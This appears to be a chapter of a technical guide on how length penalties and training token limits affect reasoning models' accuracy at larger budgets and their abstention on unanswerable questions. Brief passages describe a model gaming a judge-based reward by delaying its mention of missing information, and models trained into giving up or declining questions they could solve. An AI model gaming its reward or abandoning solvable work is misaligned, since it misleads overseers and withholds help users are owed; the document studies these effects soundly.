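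### What a training limit does at larger budgets

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy at budgets reaching at least eight times the training limit. Their reward had no explicit length term, only the hard cut-off from the stopping calculation. Many developers use such a cut-off simply to keep training affordable.

The researchers trained three small models on DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-4B had a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B had limits of 1,024 or 2,048. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 problems per step. They ran each of the six combinations of model and limit with three random seeds, then tested each run on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with three responses per problem.

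The average results for Qwen3.5-4B were:

| Token budget in the test | Starting model | Trained with a 4K limit | Trained with an 8K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 0.0% | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| 4K | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8K | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16K | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32K | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| 64K | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% |

The model trained with an 8K-token limit beat the starting model by 42.4 points at that limit but trailed it by 24.6 points at 64K. With 64K tokens available, it used only about 6,200 on average, compared with 27,300 for the starting model. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, meaning that the limit still shapes the model's responses after the developer removes it.

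All 18 runs showed the same reversal, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In all six combinations, the trained model was still ahead of the starting model at twice its training limit but behind at eight times the limit, so a test that only doubled the budget would have missed the reversal. A safer rule is to keep doubling the budget until the comparison model's accuracy stops rising. The starting model gained 13 points between 32K and 64K, so its accuracy may keep rising beyond 64K.

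#### How much of the gain comes from finishing

With an 8K-token budget, the starting model failed to finish 95% of its AIME responses, which accounts for much of its low score. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced it to answer when it reached the limit, its accuracy rose from 5.6% to 21.7%, closing a little over a third of the gap to the trained model. The remaining gap suggests that the model learned during training to reach answers in fewer tokens.

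On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forcing an answer at 4K raised the starting model's accuracy from 4.0% to 60.3%. The model trained with a 4K limit scored 67.2%. Most of the trained model's apparent gain came from stopping in time, and a developer could have obtained that part without training by forcing an answer.

#### Making the trained model continue

Zavidnyi and colleagues also ran a continuation test, like the one in the previous section, on the model trained with a 4K limit. They used "Wait" to make it continue up to four times. At the 64K budget, accuracy on AIME did not change, though the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per problem. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

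They conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning rather than just teaching it to stop early. The AIME result is consistent with that, but the test was weak. Even with the additional tokens, the model wrote less than a third as much as the starting model. In one published trace, it responded to the prompting with "Actually I already did this twice and it's correct." If the model only rechecks its answer, the test doesn't show what it could do with 20,000 more tokens of new work.

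#### Where the limit did less harm

The loss also appeared when the researchers trained on 104 kinds of generated puzzle instead of mathematics problems. After training on the puzzles with a 4K limit, Qwen3.5-4B scored 31.1 points higher on AIME than the starting model at 4K, but 25.0 points lower at 64K.

On science questions, the model trained on mathematics with an 8K limit came close to what a developer would want. It lost only 2.2 points at 64K, and its average response fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560.

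On LiveCodeBench, the reported loss was even smaller, at 1.0 point, with responses averaging 8,310 tokens instead of 38,320. But the 1.0-point figure understates the loss, because the starting model hadn't finished 45% of its programs at 64K, and all of those counted as wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer, its accuracy rose from 44.4% to 54.3%. The trained model finished every response and scored 43.4%, so the gap in what the two models could solve was closer to 11 points.

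### Causes and remedies

Zavidnyi and colleagues had no control run with a limit high enough to be harmless, but they did rerun the 8K training of Qwen3.5-4B with one change at a time, which narrows down the cause. Each figure below is the difference in AIME accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points:

| Change to the standard training | At 8K | At 64K |
|---|---|---|
| None | +41.3 | −22.3 |
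| Dividing by a constant instead of response length | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak KL penalty (0.001) | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Strong KL penalty (0.01) | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Extra penalty just below the limit | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Leaving unfinished responses out of training | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Forcing an answer from unfinished responses | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Easier training problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder training problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | +34.2 | −24.2 |

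Each of these is a single run, so differences of a few points between rows may be chance.

In the second row, replacing GRPO's averaging over response length with the constant from Dr. GRPO made almost no difference, which largely rules out that averaging as a cause.

Reinforcement learning itself isn't necessary for the effect either. Zavidnyi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model directly on two sets of its own correct responses. Training on responses that had ended naturally within 4K tokens raised accuracy at 64K by 4.3 points. For the second set, the researchers took responses that had run past 4K, cut them off there, forced an answer, and kept only those with the right one. Training on these lowered accuracy at 64K by 38.4 points. The researchers write that the two sets differ only in whether the reasoning ended naturally, but the sets probably differ in difficulty too, because problems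 that the model finishes within 4K tokens tend to be easier. Even so, only the second set taught the model to answer in the middle of its work.

The loss was also larger when the starting model often could not finish the training problems within the limit. It failed to finish 24% of its GSM8K responses within 8K tokens, compared with 79% on DeepScaleR and 99% on the harder set. The loss at 64K was 6.8 points after training on GSM8K and over 22 after training on either of the other two. A developer can measure the share of unfinished responses before training by sampling a few hundred. If it is high, the limit will penalize much of the model's normal reasoning.

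#### What the remedies cost

A KL penalty penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model's behavior. The stronger penalty reduced the loss at 64K by 13.7 points but also reduced the gain at 8K by 18.1. The weaker one changed little. A developer can adjust the penalty's strength to balance the gain against the loss, but in these runs it did not preserve the gain while preventing the loss.

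Leaving unfinished responses out of training removes the zero reward they would otherwise get, but this helped only slightly, probably because long solutions still earned nothing while short ones earned full credit. An extra penalty over the last 512 tokens before the limit made the loss worse.

Forcing an answer worked best at large budgets. When a training response reached the limit, the system ended the reasoning and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer, so a long response could still earn the full reward. This nearly eliminated the loss at 64K, but also the gain at 8K.

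Part of that loss may come from how the researchers measured it. In training, the system requested an answer when the model reached the limit, so the model had little incentive to learn to finish by itself. The 8K test included no such request, and every unfinished response scored 0. A developer whose product also forces an answer at the limit might keep more of the gain, and should test the model under the conditions it will run in.

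Stating the token budget in the prompt did not solve the problem. A separate run had a 16K limit, which the prompt stated throughout training. When the researchers removed the statement and allowed 64K tokens, the model scored 65.0%, compared with 76.1% for the starting model.

These findings seem to conflict with DLER, in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a 4,000-token limit kept its AIME accuracy while writing about a quarter as much. One possible reason is that Zavidnyi and colleagues used standard GRPO, without DLER's three changes. Another is that the DLER model started at 55% on AIME 2024, so it may have had less long-reasoning skill to lose. Running the DLER recipe on Qwen3.5-4B and testing it at 64K would help distinguish these explanations.

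### DeepSeek-V3.2 and its less penalized sister

Evidence from a much larger model comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2*. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale with a reduced length penalty and reported accuracy and average output for both models. The last column divides the extra tokens by the gain in accuracy:

| Test | V3.2 | Speciale | Extra tokens per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16,000 tokens) | 96.0% (23,000) | about 240,000 |
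| HMMT February 2025 | 92.5% (19,000) | 99.2% (27,000) | about 120,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) | about 290,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) | about 250,000 |

The first three tests are competition mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. Speciale scored higher on all four, though on AIME the difference is less than one problem in 30.

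DeepSeek attributes V3.2's lower scores to its length constraint, but the comparison with Speciale can't establish that because the two models' training also differed in other ways. Speciale trained only on reasoning data, while V3.2 also trained on tasks with software tools and on general human preferences. Speciale also used the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, a project on mathematical proofs. That could have raised its mathematics scores under any length penalty. It is less likely to explain Speciale's higher score on LiveCodeBench (88.7%, compared with 83.3% for V3.2), but training only on reasoning data might.

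Even if the penalty caused the whole difference, V3.2 was giving up in the sense used here only if a right answer was worth more than the tokens needed to get it. If a right answer is worth 100,000 tokens, the value used in earlier examples, V3.2's shorter responses are the better choice on all four tests, but at 300,000 tokens, Speciale's longer responses are better on all four. A mathematician working on one important problem and a company answering millions of routine questions could reasonably disagree about which model stops at the right point.

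### A case where easy problems suffered more

Arora and Zanette published an early set of results by difficulty, and included a control run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the reward described earlier, in which α sets the largest deduction for a long correct answer. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on grade-school problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH500) and competition problems (AIME 2024):

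| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.6% (1,626) | 93.3% (4,044) | 55.7% (13,173) |
| Control run, α = 0 | 93.6% (1,346) | 92.7% (3,340) | 53.7% (11,725) |
| α = 0.05 | 92.7% (943) | 92.3% (3,259) | 56.0% (10,768) |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7% (813) | 92.1% (2,824) | 51.3% (10,893) |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9% (249) | 88.3% (1,978) | 53.3% (9,209) |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3% (106) | 83.3% (1,719) | 51.3% (9,832) |

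The paper's introduction describes savings of about 50% on GSM8K with similar accuracy, 30% on MATH500 with a 1% loss, and 16% on AIME with a slight gain. No single model in the table produced all three results. The first two match the α = 0.1 model, whose AIME accuracy was 4.4 points below the starting model's. The slight gain on AIME matches the α = 0.05 model, which had smaller savings on the other tests. The results for each α should be reported together because a customer can deploy only one of these models at a time.

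The largest clear losses were on the easy problems. Compared with the control run, α = 0.4 reduced tokens on GSM8K by 92% and accuracy by 11.3 points. On AIME, it reduced tokens by 16% and accuracy by 2.4 points. One reason may be that this reward's pressure to shorten responses does not ease when they are already short. At 106 tokens, the model had little room to write out the steps of a word problem.

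The table shows that a test of only hard problems would have missed the main damage. But the AIME column can't show that accuracy on hard problems was unaffected. With 30 problems and ten responses to each, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, and accuracy moves up and down as α rises.

The savings are also smaller when measured against the control run. At α = 0.2, the model used 30% fewer tokens on AIME than the starting model but only 21% fewer than the control run. Training with the length term did better than cutting responses off. With a 12,000-token limit, the starting model averaged 8,911 tokens on AIME with 48.0% accuracy, compared with 9,209 tokens and 53.3% for the model trained at α = 0.2.

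When Arora and Zanette tried adding the division by the group's standard deviation, length fell rapidly during training, and accuracy fell sharply with it.

### When the most common answer keeps improving

So far, accuracy has meant the chance that a single response is right. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* that this chance can fall as responses get longer, while another measure of ability rises.

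They trained three small models with several length terms, including Arora and Zanette's reward and the Adaptive Length Penalty, and varied the strength of each. The resulting models differed mainly in how much they wrote. They set the training limit at 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of responses exceeded it at the start, which makes the kind of harm Zavidnyi and colleagues observed less of a concern.

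In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, for example, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with the Adaptive Length Penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a length term scored 19.5% with over 12,000. By this measure, the length term improved accuracy and shortened responses.

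Nohara and colleagues then looked at all the answers each model gave to a problem, using 64 responses per problem on the AIME tests and 16 on MATH-500. They measured two things:

- Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is right.
- Mode leakage is the average share of responses that give some other answer.

Mode accuracy generally kept rising with length, even where single-response accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. Mode leakage also rose at long lengths. The longer-reasoning models' most common answer was correct on more problems, but they gave other answers more often.

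A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two models each answer two problems ten times:

| | Right answers to problem 1 | Right answers to problem 2 | Single-response accuracy | Mode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10, with 6 giving the same wrong answer | 55% | 50% |
| Longer reasoning | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10, with 6 different wrong answers | 50% | 100% |

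The first model scores higher on single responses. But if a user asks each model ten times and takes the most common answer, the second gets both problems right and the first gets only one.

A test with one response per problem can't distinguish these cases, because it can't show which answer is most common. A developer who relied on it could conclude that a length term had only removed waste, when the right answer had also stopped being the model's most common one on some hard problems. Sixteen responses per problem are enough to begin checking for this, and the developer can use the same responses to estimate solve rates. Single-response accuracy matters more for someone who reads one reply, while the most common answer matters more for a system that takes a vote among many.

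Responses that never finish may explain part of the decline. Nohara and colleagues retested one model with a limit of 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000 and found the same pattern, which shows that the smaller limit didn't cause it. But most responses that ran past 32,000 tokens also ran past 64,000. If models that reason longer get stuck more often, their single-response accuracy would fall even if their finished answers were just as consistent. Reporting accuracy among finished responses would help settle this.

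The peak did not appear on every test. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy rose with length over almost the whole range for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that even their longest-reasoning models had not reached the best length for problems this hard. A penalty strength chosen on easier tests could therefore cut useful reasoning on harder ones.

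### Reading the results

The table below lists patterns a developer may find when comparing a length-trained model with its control run, with a likely explanation and a next step for each.

| Length-trained model compared with the control run | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy at small budgets and equal accuracy at large ones | More efficient reasoning | Check hard problems separately |
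| Equal accuracy on easy problems and lower accuracy on hard ones | Giving up, or lost skill | Run the continuation test, and consider a length term that depends on difficulty |
| Lower accuracy on easy problems and similar accuracy on hard ones | Too much pressure on short responses | Reduce the length term or stop charging below a minimum length |
| Higher single-response accuracy and lower mode accuracy | More consistent answers, with fewer problems within reach | Decide whether users will rely on one response or a vote |
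| Higher accuracy at small budgets and lower accuracy at large ones | Lost benefit from longer reasoning | Compare the loss with the cost of the tokens |
| Similar accuracy at every budget, with both models below the starting model at large ones | A shared cause, such as the training limit | Raise the limit in both runs |

A loss that appears only at large token budgets is easy to miss, but it isn't always a reason to reject a model. If a product never allows more than 8K tokens, the Qwen3.5-4B model trained with that limit is far better at competition mathematics than its starting model. At 64K, the starting model's solve rate was 24.6 percentage points higher, but it used about 21,100 more tokens per problem, or about 86,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer. For a product that allows 64K, the starting model is the better choice only if an additional right answer is worth more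 than those extra tokens.

The continuation test helps the developer decide what to do about such a loss. If extra tokens raise the trained model's accuracy, the model still has the skill but has learned to stop too soon, and the developer may be able to recover some of the loss by making it continue at inference time. If extra tokens don't help, the developer will probably have to retrain the model with a higher limit or a stronger tie to the starting model. A separate question is whether the model will think longer when a user asks it to, which matters most when its first answer was a guess.

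The results for Qwen3.5-4B illustrate the last row of the table. Suppose a developer had trained two versions of the model with an 8K limit, one with a length term and one without. Both might score about 54% at 64K, which would make the length term seem harmless. The developer would need the starting model's score of 78% to see that both versions had lost the same ability, and that removing the length term would not restore it.

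## Testing whether the model says when it cannot answer

A larger token budget doesn't help with a question that has no answer. In the missing-file example, the model should ask for the file, and further reasoning only uses more tokens. If the user asks whether 2,047 is prime, a model that stops after dividing by 19 and replies "I can't tell" has given up, because the next division would have settled it. Both replies are abstentions, so a test that only counts abstentions would score the good one and the bad one the same.

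A length term could make both replies more common or both rarer. A guess can be as short as an abstention, and in the stopping calculation the choice between them depends on how the reward scores errors. The developer therefore has to measure the effect on questions whose type is known in advance.

### Questions with no answer and questions that are too hard

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test that separates the two. It has 458 solvable problems and 441 that are self-contradictory or have no solution. For mazes, a program puts an obstacle at a point that every route passes through. For competition mathematics, a language model adds a contradiction to a solvable problem, and the researchers checked the final test set by hand.

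The models that were better at solving problems were not always better at recognising contradictory ones. In mathematics, Gemini 3 solved 95.0% of the solvable problems but recognised only 21.2% of the contradictory ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 85.0% and recognised 40.3%. On the mazes, both models recognised at least 91% of the impossible ones.

In their training method, Peng and colleagues also gave the model two ways to decline, one for problems that have no solution and one for problems beyond its ability. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable costs 0.5. Admitting that a problem is too hard earns a reward that depends on the model's solve rate:

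reward for admitting = λ × (target accuracy − solve rate)

Here λ weights the whole term rather than each token. Admitting that it cannot answer raises the model's reward on problems it rarely solves and lowers it on problems it usually solves. This is sensible, but the solve rate depends on how many tokens the model uses. If a length term has already trained the model to stop early, it solves fewer long problems, and this reward then encourages it to decline problems it could have solved.

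*Stop Before You Fail* (2025) is more accepting of models declining hard problems. Its system prompt tells a model to admit when a problem is beyond it, outline an approach, and avoid spending too long, because long attempts keep the user waiting. This is good advice only if a longer attempt would rarely succeed, which the continuation test can check.

### Building pairs of questions

The cleanest way to test abstention is to pair each answerable question with a nearly identical one that is missing information needed to answer it. A model that declines every long or unfamiliar question will then do badly on the answerable questions.

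*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) defines an underspecified problem as one where the given facts and rules do not determine the value it asks for. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now, which cannot be worked out without the starting number. The researchers make each benchmark problem by withholding a value that the solution needs, so that one more value would be enough to reach the answer.

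In the original benchmark, the model picks the right question to ask from a list. Li and colleagues rate each problem by its number of variables, its number of rules, the number of steps between the missing value and the answer, and the number of random guesses it would take to find that value. These ratings let a developer see whether a model overlooks missing values only when they are many steps from the answer. Leading models of the time scored over 80% on the grade-school problems but only 40–50% on logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

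*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or ask about events after the model's training. Others are subjective, leave out necessary facts, or are unclear about what the user wants. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

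For three sets of mathematics and science problems, the researchers copied each answerable problem and deleted everything before the final question. This is quick to do, but it makes the missing information very obvious. A model could pass this test and still fail to notice when a single number is missing, so the QuestBench method is a harder test.

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, shows whether a model abstains too often. Two reasoning models had 24% lower recall on average than the ordinary chat models they came from. Raising the reasoning budget of one of them, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. These are old models, but the result gives some reason to think that shorter reasoning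 might help with abstention.

In the unanswerable part of FaithEval, each question comes with a passage that does not contain the answer, and the score is the share of replies that acknowledge this. Used alone, this part has no matching answerable questions, so a model that always declined to answer would score 100%.

### People and models on the same questions

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) began with a human baseline. The researchers took 12 questions each from QuestBench and AbstentionBench and gave six of the 24 to each of 126 people. Participants first chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", then typed the answer or explained what was missing. Excluding people who failed an attention check left 83 participants.

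People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though they did better on answerable ones. They took about the same time on both kinds. The instructions had warned them that some questions had no definite answer and shown them an example, so the setting favoured abstention.

The reasoning models got a similar warning that information might be missing, and were told in the prompt to stop immediately if they found that it was. They still abstained on unanswerable questions less reliably than people did, and less reliably than they answered the answerable ones. Their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The ordinary chat versions of the same models were better at abstaining than at answering, which points to reasoning training as the cause.

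To see where the extra tokens went, the researchers had another language model read each trace sentence by sentence and mark the first statement that something was missing. That statement came within about the first quarter of the trace. The rest might be redundant, but I would not treat all of it as waste, because a model that finds an apparent gap still has to check whether other facts fill it.

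The marking method probably also makes the first mention look earlier than it is. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of sentence, was 0.87. If it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary sentences, with independent errors, a trace with 20 ordinary sentences before the real mention would have a 64% chance of being marked too early.

### The SURE reward

Tsvilodub and colleagues then designed a reward, called SURE, that charges only for what follows the first mention of missing information:

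reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

The trace has n sentences, and sentence k is the first that mentions a gap. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. If the judge finds no mention of a gap, the last term is zero. The formula gives these rewards:

| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Notes the gap at sentence 10, abstains after sentence 12 | 0.917 |
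| Unanswerable | Notes the gap at sentence 10, abstains after sentence 40 | 0.625 |
| Unanswerable | Never mentions a gap, guesses | 0.5 |
| Unanswerable | Notes the gap at sentence 10, guesses after sentence 40 | 0.125 |
| Answerable | Never mentions a gap, answers correctly | 1 |
| Answerable | Suspects a gap at sentence 10, resolves it, answers correctly after sentence 40 | 0.625 |

A correct response always earns more than an incorrect one, as it should. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a model that raises a reasonable doubt and settles it earns less than one that never raised it. Wrong guesses also earn more when the trace does not mention that information is missing.

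A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later. Tsvilodub and colleagues noted this possibility and checked for it on unanswerable questions. While the traces got shorter overall, the first mention stayed in about the same place in the smaller models and moved earlier in the largest. The check doesn't show whether the models began to suppress doubts on answerable questions.

### Three rewards on the same training questions

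The researchers trained four models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using GRPO with three different rewards:

- Accuracy only gives 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise.
- Accuracy with a length penalty also takes off 0.0001 for each token beyond the first 200, or beyond the first 512 for the largest model.
- SURE uses the formula above.

The first of these is the control run for the second. The last two columns of the table below show how many more tokens the smaller models wrote when a different prompt described the task as very important and asked for detailed reasoning.

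| Training | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Extra tokens when asked, unanswerable | Extra tokens when asked, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | – | 293 | 160 |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 | 341 | 158 |
| Accuracy with length penalty | 243 | 275 | −0.09 | 103 | 91 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −0.03 | 354 | 134 |

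The plain length penalty shortened traces on unanswerable questions by 81%, but it also reduced accuracy the most. Its traces were close to the length at which the penalty starts to apply, on both answerable and unanswerable questions. On unanswerable questions, SURE saved about two-thirds as many tokens as the length penalty, and it lost much less accuracy.

#### Where the gain in abstention came from

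Abstention improved under all three rewards, so brevity can't fully explain the improvement. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and every reward gave full marks for abstaining on them. A wrongful abstention and a wrong answer both count as incorrect, so a model that gets 70% of answerable questions right when it tries does better by abstaining whenever the chance that a question is unanswerable exceeds 0.7 / 1.7, or 41%. In this training set, that chance is about 60% before the model reads the question. In a product where 5% of questions lack the information needed to answer them, the model should answer by default.

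The breakdown by question type supports this explanation. The figures below are for the smaller models on AbstentionBench, leaving out subjective questions and those with a false premise:

| Training | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy only | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy with length penalty | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| SURE | 0.77 | 0.72 |

On this test, the control run learned to abstain as often as the length-penalised run, though it wrote nearly five times as much on unanswerable questions. The penalty lowered accuracy by 5 points. SURE raised abstention less than either run did, but it shortened the traces without lowering accuracy.

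Individual models differ from the average. For Qwen3-4B, adding the length penalty to the accuracy reward raised abstention recall from 72.8% to 87.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 76.8% to 62.8%. These changes are almost equal in size and opposite in direction, which suggests that the model became more likely to abstain on questions in general. To confirm this, the researchers would need to report how many answerable questions the model declined and how many it got wrong under each reward. They report wrongful abstention only for the SURE version of this model, which declined 18.4% of answerable questions in a separate comparison.

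#### Thinking longer on request

The length-penalised models also responded less to requests for detailed reasoning, adding 103 tokens on unanswerable questions compared with 341 for the control run. The researchers take this as a loss of flexibility. Relative to their usual length, though, these models increased their reasoning at least as much as the control run did. Their total was still only about 350 tokens, so if the first answer was a guess, a user who asked for more thought would get little extra reasoning. It would be useful to know whether the extra tokens corrected any answers, because a model can write more without answering more accurately.

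### What other kinds of shortening do

Many developers will train with a length term on ordinary problems and no unanswerable ones. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to that case. The researchers took models that others had trained or modified to reason briefly and compared them with their original versions. Several of these models used L1, in which the prompt sets the length.

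| Model | Method | FaithEval score, before → after | Average tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1, exact length | 51.0 → 34.6 | 1,125 → 395 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Thinkless | 53.2 → 36.4 | 487 → 691 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1, exact length | 60.2 → 56.4 | 373 → 362 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1, exact length | 75.8 → 79.0 | 523 → 373 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Averaging two models' weights | 68.4 → 71.4 | 398 → 95 |

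L1 hurt the smallest model badly and seemed to help the largest. Model size is one explanation, since the two 1.5-billion-parameter models lost about 16 points each and no larger model in the study lost more than 4 under any method. A small model may have a weaker tendency to decline to answer, which further training can more easily overwrite.

L1 also shortened traces by different amounts, cutting the smallest model's by 65%, the 7B model's by 3% and the 8B model's by 29%. But the amount of shortening can't fully explain the changes in score, and the method seems to matter more. Thinkless, which trains a model to decide when to reason at length, lowered the score by 17 points even though traces on this test became longer. Averaging the weights of two models cut traces by 76% without lowering the score.

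Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues took one response per question, always choosing the most likely next token, so their scores don't measure how much repeated samples would vary. The FaithEval scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 questions. If so, the fall of 16.4 points is about 5.3 standard errors and hard to attribute to chance, but the rise of 3.2 points for Qwen3-8B is only about 1.2 standard errors. I read the results as a clear loss in one model and no clear change in the other.

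Even a real rise would be ambiguous, because the study scored only the unanswerable questions. It also does not carry over to other kinds of refusal. The same L1 training lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%, and the model completed more harmful tasks when acting as an agent.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model can fail to abstain because it didn't notice that information was missing, or because it noticed and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measure these two failures separately. They have a language model read the reasoning trace to judge whether the tested model noticed the missing information, then check whether the tested model abstained in its final answer.

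Before any extra training, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model detected that 45.3% of unanswerable questions could not be answered, but abstained on only 18.6%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. For both models, about 60% of the responses that identified the problem still gave an answer. Reinforcement learning with credit for abstaining reduced that share to 19% for the DeepSeek model and 8% for the Qwen model.

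*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports two versions of this failure in mathematics problems. Some responses invented the missing fact, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and calculated an answer from it. Others kept going over the gap until they ran out of tokens. When the researchers repeatedly interrupted responses of the second kind to ask for an answer, more than half gave a correct "I don't know" at least once. A few of these may have been luck, because each response was interrupted many times.

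Stopping such a model early can therefore raise abstention without retraining. Dynasor, which stops the model when its trial answers agree, raised abstention in a 7-billion-parameter model from 21.1% to 56.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 69.7% to 62.7%. Part of the gain probably comes from the model finishing its response at all, because a response that runs out of tokens does not count as an abstention.

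#### A length term that applies only to failures

Gu and colleagues also tested a length term designed for this problem. Their model first writes a short judgement of whether the question is answerable, then either abstains at once or starts solving. The length term adds or subtracts at most 0.1, and only for unsuccessful responses. It favours shorter responses when the model fails to abstain on an unanswerable question, and longer ones when it fails to solve an answerable question. The reward deducts a full point for abstaining on an answerable question but nothing for a wrong answer.

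They trained each model with and without the length term:

| | DeepSeek 14B, without | DeepSeek 14B, with | Qwen 30B, without | Qwen 30B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable questions | 79.7% | 88.5% | 67.7% | 72.4% |
| Abstained on answerable questions | 5.9% | 7.6% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Answered answerable questions correctly | 87.0% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 93.4% |
| Tokens, unanswerable | 522 | 349 | 694 | 343 |
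| Tokens, answerable | 1,573 | 845 | 1,658 | 810 |

This is better evidence for a length term than the SURE study. Appropriate abstentions rose by 9 and 5 points, and wrongful ones by less than 2. But Gu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of the difference may come from the random seed.

The last row is the most surprising. Responses to answerable questions became about half as long, even though the length term never favours shorter responses to those questions. The models seem to have learned to stop early on unanswerable questions and then done the same on answerable ones. This did little harm here, but the models were capable of answering most of the questions. Harder questions would better test whether it makes the models less persistent.

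The share of noticed gaps that lead to abstention can be misleading when a length term in the reward changes what the model writes down. Suppose a model mentions the gap in 50 of 100 unanswerable questions and abstains on 20 of those 50, a rate of 40%. If training removes 25 of the mentions from responses that end in a guess, the rate rises to 80% even though the model still abstains on only 20 questions. Developers should report the number of abstentions alongside the rate.

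### A test procedure

The following test compares the starting model, the control run and the length-trained model.

1. Collect answerable questions and make an unanswerable partner for each by removing one necessary value. Check by hand that the remaining facts don't determine the answer.
2. Add a separate set of answerable questions that the control run rarely solves.
3. Give each model every question with a prompt that does not mention missing information. Repeat with a prompt that does, if the product will use one.
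4. Sort the responses into right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and unfinished responses.
5. Where the model abstains on an unanswerable question, check that it names the missing value.
6. Report the abstention rate for each of the three sets of questions, with accuracy on the answerable ones.

The fifth step follows Zhai, Liang and Kang's point in *Abstain-R1* that a reliable model should explain what is missing when it declines to answer. It also catches a model that has learned to say "there is not enough information" as a stock phrase. With QuestBench-style pairs, the developer knows which value is missing and can check the model's explanation against it.

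Wrongful abstention needs its own figure because a rise in recall can mean two different things:

| | Control run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable questions | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Abstains on answerable questions | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Difference | 55 points | 75 points | 55 points |

Model A has become better at recognising unanswerable questions. Model B abstains more on everything and is no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A similar check is to count the pairs in which a model answers the answerable question correctly and abstains on the unanswerable one, since a model that always abstains scores zero.

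How much needless abstention hurts users depends on how often their questions lack the information needed to answer them. Suppose a model abstains on 83% of unanswerable questions and 18% of answerable ones, close to the figures for the SURE version of Qwen3-4B. If 50 out of 1,000 user questions were unanswerable, the model would rightly decline about 42 of them and wrongly decline 171 of the other 950, so about four in five of its abstentions would be mistakes. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, fewer than one in five abstentions would be mistakes.

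#### Errors in scoring and sample size

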